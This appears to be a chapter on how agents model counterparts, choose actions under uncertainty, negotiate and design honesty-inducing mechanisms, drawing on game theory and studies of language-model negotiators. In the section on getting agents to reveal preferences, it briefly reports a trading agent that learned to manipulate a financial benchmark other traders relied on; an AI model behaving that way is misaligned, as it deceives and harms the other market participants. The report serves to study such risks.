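Suppose an ordinary driver at the junction thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will go. Going is worth 3 − 13 × 0.1 = 1.7 to the driver, so the driver goes. The city then introduces a charge worth 2 for going first, whether or not there is a crash. Going is now worth −0.3, so the driver should wait. An agent that knows the driver's rewards and beliefs can predict this before seeing any new encounters. A policy model trained on the old data will still predict that the driver goes, so the two cars may wait for each other.

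The advantage disappears if the inferred rewards are wrong. For example, Game Y in the stag hunt fitted all the data but led to the wrong prediction once player 1 switched to hare.

DUOS does not infer its counterpart's rewards, but it does read its own, so it can respond to some changes in incentives. Lee and colleagues took a version trained on the prisoner's dilemma and had it play chicken without further training. In a tournament without one of the strongest competitors, it scored 1.81 per round, compared with 2.11 for a version trained on chicken. Much of what it had learned was still useful, but some was specific to the prisoner's dilemma.

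A counterpart may change its behaviour because the agent is modelling it, even if the incentives stay the same. Suppose a seeker notices that a hider hides on the left 60% of the time. The seeker's best response is to look on the left every time. A hider that notices this will move to the right, so the seeker's model will become inaccurate because the seeker acted on it.

Better learning can solve this only up to a point. Albrecht and Stone cite a result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that players' predictions become accurate over time if the players give some probability to everything that can happen. Albrecht and Stone also cite later work showing that, in certain games, players cannot both predict each other correctly and respond optimally to their predictions.

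A builder can prepare an agent for adaptive counterparts by training it against them. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit DUOS and added them to its training population. In matching pennies, this lowered its *exploitability*, the amount it can lose to a counterpart that targets its weaknesses, from 0.376 to 0.144. Anyone who uses a policy model should also keep checking its predictions after the agent starts acting on them, because accuracy on recordings made beforehand is weak evidence of how the counterpart will respond.

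## Choosing an action while others' rewards remain uncertain

An agent rarely predicts its counterpart perfectly, so it needs a rule for acting on predictions that may be wrong. At the unmarked junction, it should go if q, the probability that the other driver is hurried, is below 0.23. This rule is easy to apply if the agent has a reliable estimate of q. But suppose its best guess is 0.2, and it has so few records that the true value could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Going is worth 3 − 13q on average, so it could be worth anywhere from −2.2 to 1.7, while waiting is always worth 0.

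### Four rules at the junction

When q is 0.2, going is worth 0.4, so an agent that acts on its best guess will go. An agent that wants to make its worst possible outcome as good as it can will wait, because it could lose 2.2 by going.

The agent could also minimise its worst *regret*, the gap between what its action earns and what the best action would have earned. If it goes and q is 0.4, its regret is 2.2. If it waits and q is 0.1, its regret is 1.7. Waiting has the smaller worst regret, so the agent waits.

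Alternatively, the agent can *probe* by taking a small action to see how the counterpart responds. Suppose it rolls forward slowly and watches whether the other driver brakes. This reveals the driver's type, but the delay reduces the agent's reward by 0.3. The agent then goes only if the driver is patient, and earns 3(1 − q) − 0.3 on average.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.7 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
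| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, then go or wait | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Probing yields the highest reward at every value of q in the range, so an agent that can probe with this little loss should do so, regardless of which other rule it prefers.

If the agent can't probe, its choice depends on which value of q it treats as true. Under the best-guess rule it uses 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.23, so it goes. Under the worst-case rule it uses 0.4 and waits. Minimising the worst regret gives the same choice here as using the midpoint of the range, 0.25, so the agent also waits. If the range were 0.1 to 0.3, the midpoint would be 0.2 and the agent would go, but under the worst-case rule it would still wait.

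Acting on the best guess is defensible when the guess comes from plenty of relevant data, the agent will have many similar encounters, and no single loss is ruinous. Over 1,000 meetings, the agent earns about 400 if the true value of q is 0.2, but loses about 2,200 if it is 0.4.

The guess also has to be a probability, because an agent that plans only for the most likely type will go even at q = 0.4 and lose 2.2 on average. Jain and colleagues' simulated robot similarly lost time when it planned only for the most probable goal, because it sometimes entered the intersection at the same moment as the other car and both had to brake.

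The worst-case rule is suited to situations where harm is irreversible or where counterparts will pick whatever hurts the agent most. It works only if the agent has a tolerable fallback, and its result depends entirely on the upper end of the range for q. An agent that can't rule out q = 1 will wait at every junction, and if the other car runs the same software, neither will ever cross.

Minimising regret is useful when nobody can justify a single value for q and ignoring the possible gains would be too cautious. Its weakness is that adding an option can change the agent's choice between the others. Suppose the agent could also race across, which earns 7 if the other driver waits and loses 30 in a crash. Racing is worth 3.3 at q = 0.1, which raises the worst regret of waiting to 3.3. Going still has a worst regret of 2.2, and racing has one of 7.8. Adding racing therefore makes the agent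 switch from waiting to going, even though it doesn't choose to race.

### When a probe is worth its cost

An imperfect probe can still be worthwhile. Suppose rolling forward identifies either type of driver correctly 90% of the time. At q = 0.2, the agent's average reward would then be 1.66 after the deduction for probing, compared with 0.4 for going at once. Probing remains the better choice as long as it identifies the driver correctly more than about 61% of the time.

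Information has value only when it can change a decision. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) traces this principle to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. For example, a hurried driver and a competitive one both always go at this junction, so the agent should give up no reward to tell them apart here. It should also skip the probe if it is already nearly certain, which means a q below 0.03 or above 0.9 when a perfect probe reduces its reward by 0.3.

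Some probes reduce an agent's reward much more than they appear to, because they change the counterpart's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a single defection makes a grim player defect in every later round. A driver may also notice the probe and pretend to be in a hurry.

Agents that never probe their opponents can remain ignorant about them. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined language models' beliefs about their opponents during play and found that models acted better in most games when they had identified the opponent correctly. Before a model had tried a different move against a grim player, its belief about the opponent was unrelated to the best action. Against tit-for-tat, the models misidentified their opponent in almost half of the rounds. Correct identification mattered most when the best response was to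 cooperate, because the models tended to defect when they were unsure.

### Exploiting a model within a loss budget

In a repeated contest, an agent can compromise by relying on its model of the counterpart only as far as it can tolerate the losses if the model is wrong. In hide-and-seek with 1 point at stake per round, a seeker that looks left half the time breaks even against any hider. If its model predicts that the hider will be on the left 60% of the time, always looking left should earn 0.2 per round, but it would lose 1 per round if the hider started always hiding on the right.

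A seeker that wants to risk at most 0.1 per round can look left 55% of the time. It earns 0.02 if its model is right and loses no more than 0.1 if it is wrong. Because the possible loss is five times the gain, always looking left is worthwhile only if the seeker is more than 5/6 confident in its model.

Games with many decisions often allow a better trade-off between exploiting a model of the opponent and limiting losses if the model is wrong. Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced the *restricted Nash response* in 2007 to find such trade-offs. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes p as reflecting the agent's confidence in the model. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), this method is equivalent to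 limiting the worst-case loss and choosing the policy within that limit that does best against the model. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm instead set the limit from experience. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarizes their approach: the agent tracks how much it has gained from its opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, turn the restricted response into a procedure that an agent can run while it plays:

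1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, such as facing a bet with a strong hand.
2. Treat a frequency as a weakness only if its whole confidence interval differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than a set margin.
3. Build a model from the smallest deviations that fit the data, and compute a restricted response to it.
4. Calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against this response, and play it only if the amount is within the budget.

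The last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise the expected loss above the budget.

Li and Huang tested this on Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, with 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. The budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows average gains relative to equilibrium play over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain per hand | Largest possible expected loss per hand |
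|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.14 |
| Probe, and exploit only after proof of profit | 0.034 | No limit set |

Playing a best response half the time earned slightly more than staying within the budget, but it risked almost 14 times as much. Fixing p at 0.5 did nearly as well as adjusting it, so most of the benefit comes from the restricted response itself. The final check still matters, because a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65% in a smaller test.

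The check also protects the agent from opponents that feign weakness. One opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without the budget.

This safety makes learning slow. The agent earned only 18% of what it could have earned by knowing each opponent's policy, and it exploited 13 of the 24 opponents. Twelve of the opponents made small errors throughout their play rather than a few obvious blunders. In a longer test, the agent began to exploit 1 of these 12 within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. The method that waited for proof of profit lost money against three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive probes.

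These guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games small enough for the agent to calculate an exact best response. *Safe Equilibrium* proposes an extension to games with more players and partly shared interests, but a limit on average losses can be misleading in such games. At the junction, if q is at most 0.4, an agent that accepts an average loss of 0.5 could go 23% of the time and crash in up to 9% of meetings. The limit also excludes the other driver's losses from each crash. For cars, a limit on the probability of a crash would make more sense.

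### Agents that don't know whether their interests align

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether it is in a contest. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, studied this with a two-player public goods game. Each player has four coins and either keeps them (defects) or puts them into a common pot (cooperates). The pot is worth f times what the players put in, and they share it equally.

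| Coins at the end | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 6 each | 14 each |
| One cooperates | 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 3 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 7 for the cooperator, 11 for the defector |
| Both defect | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |

At f = 0.5, cooperation destroys coins and both players should defect. At f = 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At f = 3.5, the players' interests are fully aligned, since each does best by cooperating whatever the other does.

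Ten agents with small neural networks learned to play in random pairs, with f drawn from the range 0.5 to 3.5. They saw f exactly in some runs and with random noise in others. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, large enough to make an aligned game look competitive.

Orzan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, agents could see each other's reputations. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the rest. In the second, 90% of the reward the agents learned from was a *self-play reward*, which is what an agent would have earned against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the agents cooperated. As a benchmark, the last column gives the calculated cooperation rate of a perfectly trained selfish agent that sees one noisy reading.

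| f | No noise | Noise | Noise and reputation | Noise and self-play reward | Noise and both remedies | Selfish benchmark with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

A selfish agent should cooperate when it expects f to be above 2, because each coin it puts in the pot returns f/2 to it. Given the range of f in training, this means cooperating when its noisy reading of f is above 2, which happens 77% of the time when f is really 3.5. Noise alone therefore explains a drop in cooperation from 98% to about 77%. The further drop to 40% comes from how these agents learned, and a better learner might avoid it.

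The self-play reward works differently from better information. It makes an agent willing to cooperate in more games, because an agent playing against a copy of itself gains from cooperating whenever f is above 1. The average result falls from 3.8 coins to 3.4 at f = 0.5 but rises from 8.0 to 11.8 at f = 3.5, so the reward produces a net gain if both kinds of game are equally common.

Orzan and colleagues updated reputations only when the true f was at least 1, so whoever keeps the records must know whether f meets that threshold, which the players don't know. They also added agents that always followed the reputation rule, as far as their noisy readings of f allowed. When these agents made up 90% of the population, cooperation rose to 1.00 at f = 3.5, but also to 0.45 at f = 0.5. Adding the self-play reward cut cooperation at f = 0.5 to 0.13.

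Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models from two families negotiate over five issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same thing. The models missed the best outcome on this issue in 76.6% of deals, about as often as if they had picked at random from the deals both would accept. One reason may be that models read their own preferences into others. When a model read the same transcript but was given different payoffs of its own, its accuracy about the partner's top priority changed by 15 percentage points.

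### Knowing preferences and using them

All the rules so far assume that an agent acts sensibly on what it knows. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this by telling language models what the other side wanted. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each side had its own random weights for these terms.

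A seller can use such knowledge to make trades that help both sides. Suppose a luxury interior raises the buyer's reward by 0.10 and lowers the seller's by 0.02. Each extra $1,000 on the price lowers the buyer's reward by 0.02 and raises the seller's by 0.03. A seller that adds the interior without raising the price loses 0.02. If it raises the price by $2,000, it gains 0.04 and the buyer still gains 0.06.

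Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, with the model Qwen3-235B on both sides. Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's preferences and were advised to use it as leverage and never to concede without getting something in return. A score of 0 is equal in value to walking away, and 1 is the best possible deal. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
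|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 (0.015) | 0.446 (0.018) | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 (0.014) | 0.440 (0.018) | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 (0.015) | 0.402 (0.019) | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 (0.012) | 0.419 (0.018) | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The standard error of each change is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.021 for the buyer and 0.026 for the seller. The buyer's gain is 3.3 times its standard error, which is clear evidence of a real effect. The seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The 95% range for the seller runs from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of 0.01. The data therefore don't prove that the information hurt the seller, but they make a substantial benefit very unlikely.

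These averages appear to cover only completed deals, because the standard errors are too small to include zeros for failed talks. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes when the seller is informed (from 0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. These results depend heavily on the rise in failures from 13% to 22%, which may be due to chance. In another experiment, the same uninformed set-up failed only 5% of the time.

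The replication with DeepSeek-R1 supports the main result. Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016, well within the margin of error. The failure rate barely changed, from 11% to 10%.

The agents' reasoning suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. Informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks, although informed sellers were slower to mention the buyer's. Cosentino and colleagues then checked whether each revised offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the agent's own top priorities. Sellers tended to accommodate the buyer and usually got little or nothing in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

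In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, where negotiators stay too close to the first number they hear. That is plausible, but they did not assign opening prices at random, so the relationship might instead reflect stubborn negotiators who both open aggressively and hold out for longer. The preference lists in the prompts also sorted terms into just three levels of importance, so an agent that saw only these levels couldn't respond to small differences in weight.

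As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to write a trade plan before each offer, naming one thing to concede and one to demand. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and deals came no closer to being efficient. (A deal is efficient, or *Pareto-optimal*, if neither side can do better without making the other worse off.) The plans often made sense individually but conflicted with each other. In one case, the buyer offered a change in the down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller countered with accessories for a lower one.

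Information made deals more efficient overall. When both sides had it, the average distance to the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053. But the agent with the information didn't reliably get the benefit.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are not among the strongest models of late 2026, so their results may not carry over to newer ones. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't. Before counting the cost of delay, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible value and the weakest group captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of its negotiations, the weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which the strongest models never did.

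More capable models did not always get a larger share of the value. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 took 37.9%, slightly more than the 35.2% that the smaller GPT-5-mini took against the same seller. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to strong models from other companies. The split depended most on the level of patience set in each agent's prompt, which its principal can choose.

Newer models can also find efficient contracts in some settings. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), several negotiated deals were at or close to the exact limit of what was achievable without randomness. Neither of these studies repeats Cosentino and colleagues' comparison, so it is still unknown whether the strongest models would benefit from a list of the other side's preferences.

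Simpler games make it easier to see where the failure occurs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed policy. They trained a simple statistical tool to read each model's estimate of that policy from its internal activity. In about 95% of games, a best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model did. One cause was a bias towards any action labelled "A". Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise earnings.

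The newer GPT-5.4 mini largely closed this gap in games with two actions, but it reappeared in games with three. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4 usually chose well between two hiding places once it had the opponent's true beliefs. Negotiating a car purchase with ten terms over dozens of turns is much harder.

A builder can avoid part of the problem by having the language model estimate what the other side wants and letting ordinary code choose the offer. For the car, the code would search for the deal that gives its principal the most while giving the other side enough to accept. The code needs a margin for error because the other side may refuse an offer that is barely acceptable according to the estimates. Liang and Xu also recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before a weaker model can accept it.

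## Getting agents to reveal what they want

Cosentino and colleagues gave some of their negotiating agents a list of the other side's preferences. Real negotiators don't get such a list, so an agent might ask its counterpart what it wants. But the counterpart may gain by lying. Suppose the cars at the junction can exchange messages, and an ordinary driver announces that it is hurried. If the agent believes this, it waits, and the driver goes first and earns 3. Every ordinary driver therefore has reason to make the same announcement, so the agent learns nothing from it.

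*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *information asymmetry* for situations in which agents know different things that bear on a joint decision. Its standard example is the sale of a used car. The owner of a good car wants the buyer to know how good it is, but the buyer can't take the owner's word for it, so a sale that suits both may fall through. Artificial agents can learn to mislead others without being programmed to. The paper describes an agent that learned by trial and error to maximise its trading profit, and in the process learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders relied on.

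A designer can respond by changing the rules so that lying gains nothing, or by giving agents a way to prove what they say.

### Rules that make honesty pay

A *second-price auction* removes the reason to lie when several agents compete for the same thing. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose several delivery vans need the same charging point, and charging now is worth 12 to one of them. The table shows what this van gains, given its own bid and the highest bid among the others.

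| The van's bid | Highest other bid is 9 | Highest other bid is 11 | Highest other bid is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (honest) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The van's bid decides whether it wins, but another agent's bid sets the price. The charge is worth 12 to the van, so bidding less can only make it miss a charge priced below 12, and bidding more can only make it win one priced above 12. Bidding its true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do, and the van doesn't need to predict their bids.

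If the winner paid its own bid instead, an honest van would never gain anything. To gain, it would have to bid less than 12, and the best bid would depend on its guesses about the other vans. A van that guessed badly could lose the charging point to one that needed it less.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to divide resources and settle conflicting preferences in markets of AI agents. Bidders also need to trust the auctioneer. An auctioneer who reads the bids could invent a rival bid of 11.99 and take nearly all of the van's gain, and bidders who expect this will stop bidding honestly.

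The *revelation principle* makes it easier to work out how far clever rules can go. For any outcome that agents reach in an equilibrium of some game, however much they bluff, there is also a rule under which they report their rewards honestly and get the same outcome. For example, suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If a machine instead asks both for their values and submits half of each as a bid, a bidder with a value of 12 can report 12 and end up bidding 6, as it would have anyway. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains that an agent with a reason to lie to the machine would have had a reason to lie to itself in the original game, by acting as if its rewards were different.

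The principle is mainly useful for proving limits, since if no honest rule can reach a goal, no other rule can either. It does not imply that real agents are honest or that the outcome is good. The agents must also believe that the machine will do nothing else with their reports. Hammond and colleagues add that honest rules have often been too hard to compute in practice, though more powerful AI agents might change that.

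### The limit for one buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to prove a limit on bargaining. They make these assumptions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, and one buyer may buy it for money.
- Each knows what the object is worth to itself. The other side knows only the range of possible values and their probabilities, and the two values are independent.
- Every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.
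- Both care only about their average gain, and money is worth the same to them whatever happens to the object.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, given its own value.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining rule can guarantee that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A designer could copy the second-price auction by having the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both do best to report honestly. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, they trade, but the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so someone else has to supply the missing 0.2. This subsidy always equals the whole gain from the trade,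 which averages 1/6 if pairs that don't trade count as zero.

A better rule can't lower this bill. A buyer with a value of 0.61 can always act as if its value were 0.60. It would then get the object as often as a buyer at 0.60, on the same terms, and each time the object would be worth 0.01 more to it. A rule that elicits the truth has to leave it at least this much better off. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, and adding up these small advantages from 0 to v gives an expected gain of at least v²/2. The average over all buyers is 1/6. Sellers have the same power to pretend, so they must also expect 1/6 on average. Together, the two sides have to receive 1/3, but their trades create only 1/6. For other probabilities, the smallest subsidy that closes the gap is

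integral over t of P(seller's value is below t) × P(buyer's value is above t)

where t runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest.

Whether trade loses efficiency depends on the assumptions. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 then produces exactly the worthwhile trades, so a builder whose counterparts fall into a few well-separated types may lose nothing. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that full efficiency can also be possible if a trader's wealth affects how much it would pay, though this won't help an agent whose reward simply adds up money. The paper also cites several proofs that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so an agent that can choose where to trade should often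 prefer a busy market to a single counterpart.

### Splitting the difference

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a natural rule for the same case, where both values can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Honesty doesn't pay under this rule. If the buyer always names its true value, a seller with a value of 0.4 gains 0.09 on average by asking for 0.4, and 0.12 by asking for 0.6. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both sides shade their prices in a simple way:

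seller's price = 2/3 × seller's value + 1/4

buyer's price = 2/3 × buyer's value + 1/12

The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.8, the seller asks for 0.517, the buyer offers 0.617, and they trade at 0.567. If the buyer's value is instead 0.6, the buyer offers only 0.483 and they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

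If d is the buyer's value minus the seller's, the probability density of a positive d is 1 − d. Trade happens only when d is at least 1/4, so the average gain is the integral of d × (1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. If trade happened whenever d was positive, the integral would run from 0 to 1 and the average gain would be 1/6. The traders therefore realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game without a subsidy does better in this case.

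| Rule | Chance of a trade | Average total gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Split the difference | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |

Bluffing prevents 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the traders lose only 16% of the value. A fixed price does nearly as well and prevents bluffing, since each side can only accept or refuse, but a good price can be hard to choose. Traders would get 75% of the possible gains at a price of 0.5, but only 48% at 0.8. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that some fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

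The broker in the last row controls the only channel between the traders. It earns most by allowing a trade only when the values differ by at least 1/2, and it keeps half of the gains from those trades. Whether a platform solves the problem of private values therefore depends partly on how it makes money.

### When the alternative to a deal is a fight

A failed sale leaves both sides where they started, but a failed negotiation between states may end in war. Rational states should be able to avoid war, because it destroys things that they could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that lack of information can't by itself explain why they sometimes don't, since states could share what they know. An explanation must also include what stops them from sharing it.

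Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and only country 2 knows which. A war would therefore be worth 50 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one. Country 1 makes a single demand. If it demands 50, country 2 accepts whether it is strong or weak. If it demands 90, a weak country 2 accepts, but a strong one fights, and the war is worth 30 to country 1.

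If country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that its opponent is strong, demanding 90 gets it 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 on average. Country 1 therefore demands 90 and accepts a 30% risk of war. If war comes, each side gets 10 less than it would have from a 40–60 split.

Country 1 could ask whether country 2 is strong, but a weak country 2 would also say yes, because it would then get 50 instead of 10. Fearon shows that when announcements cost nothing to make, country 1 will make the same demand whatever country 2 announces, as long as country 1 doesn't choose its demand at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, can change this because a weak country may not find them worthwhile, but they use up some of what the two countries could have divided.

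The used-car buyer and country 1 face the same trade-off, since a tougher demand earns more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. Hammond and colleagues conclude that more capable AI may not prevent these bargaining failures by default, because they come from the agents' incentives and not from poor reasoning. In the example, country 1 goes to war three times in ten even though it reasons perfectly.

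### Evidence and unravelling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that agents who can prove their claims may end up revealing all their information, in a process called *unravelling*.

Suppose ten cars are worth 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, and each owner can show a reliable inspection report at no cost. If all owners stay silent, buyers will pay the average of 5,500. The owners of the five best cars then do better by showing their reports. The remaining cars are worth 3,000 on average, so the owners of the cars worth 4,000 and 5,000 show theirs too. This continues until only the worst car is left, so buyers can correctly infer that a car without a report is worth 1,000.

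The process can stop early for several reasons:

- Proof may be expensive. If an inspection costs 1,000, the three cheapest cars in the example remain uninspected.
- Silence may be innocent. If some owners have no way to get a report, buyers can't assume the worst about a silent owner, and owners of bad cars can hide among them.
- The evidence may be selective. A seller's agent could run 20 tests that a bad product passes 5% of the time, and would then have a 64% chance of at least one pass to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that this freedom can hurt the sender as well. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender could run, and the sender could profit from choosing among them, the sender can't do as well as it would by binding itself to a single test.
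- The agent may not want the other side to know everything. A buyer who proves that a car is worth 8,000 to it may then have to pay 8,000.

The last reason is particularly important in negotiations. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the uninformed side would take the whole surplus if it learned the truth. It finds that, in some equilibria, the informed side can be worse off with the ability to show evidence than without it. In the dispute over territory, a strong country 2 that proves its strength gets an offer of 50, which is no better than war.

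Disclosure can also expose something unrelated to the negotiation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to verify its strength would also find the weak point. With the numbers above, suppose a surprise attack on the right place adds 5 to country 1's payoff and takes 20 from country 2's, while an attack on the wrong place takes 8 from country 1's. Without inspectors, country 1 would have to guess the place and would lose 1.5 on average, so it won't attack. With inspectors, it will. Even if country 1 offered a strong country 2 the generous share of 60, the attack would leave country 2 with 40, which is less than the 50 it expects from war. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two sides may fight even though both could prove everything.

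### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each agent make its disclosure depend on what the others have bound themselves to do. It works as follows:

1. The agents have in mind a target, which specifies what each will do for every combination of private facts.
2. Each agent submits a binding device, such as a program. The device determines whom the agent will inform and how it will act, depending on the devices that the others submit.
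3. If all the devices match the target, every agent reveals its private facts to the others.
4. The devices then carry out the target action for those facts.
5. If one agent has submitted a different device, the others inform only one another. They give the deviator no information and act to keep its reward as low as they can.

In the dispute, the target could be a 40–60 split if country 2 is strong and a 90–10 split if it is weak, with no attack on the weak point in either case. Both devices would have to bind their owners to this before any inspector arrives. A strong country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak one still gets 10. Country 1's average rises from 72 to 75.

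An agent that reveals private information needs a guarantee that the recipient won't use it to make the agent worse off. The recipient's promise has to be binding before the disclosure and cover everything the recipient could do with the information, including launching a surprise attack. The disclosure must also be verifiable, because otherwise a weak country, for example, would claim to be strong. Each agent must also expect the target outcome to give it at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it, given what it knows about itself.

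If these conditions hold, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable target can be an equilibrium, including every efficient one. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assumed that neither trader could prove its value. With proof and binding conditions, the seller at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6 can agree in advance to split any gain equally, reveal their values and trade at 0.5. The traders still have to choose a target, and the buyer would prefer one that gives it nine tenths of the gain, which could also be an equilibrium.

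### Do readable programs make this easier?

People can rarely make promises as precise as those of DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, but software might be able to. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two copies of the program cooperate even in a single round. But it also defects against an equally cooperative program whose code differs by a single character.

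Caspar Oesterheld later designed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The simulated program may run its own simulation, and so on, but the small chance of cooperating unconditionally eventually ends the chain.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this design to agents with private information. Their program checks whether the other agents would disclose their information and play their part of the target, and does the same only if they would. All copies of the program use a shared random signal to decide when to stop simulating, although *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that two players do not need one.

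The design is slightly exploitable, because a program that sometimes cooperates unconditionally will sometimes do so with a cheat. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviating agent can gain at most

u × (1 / (1 − ε)² − 1)

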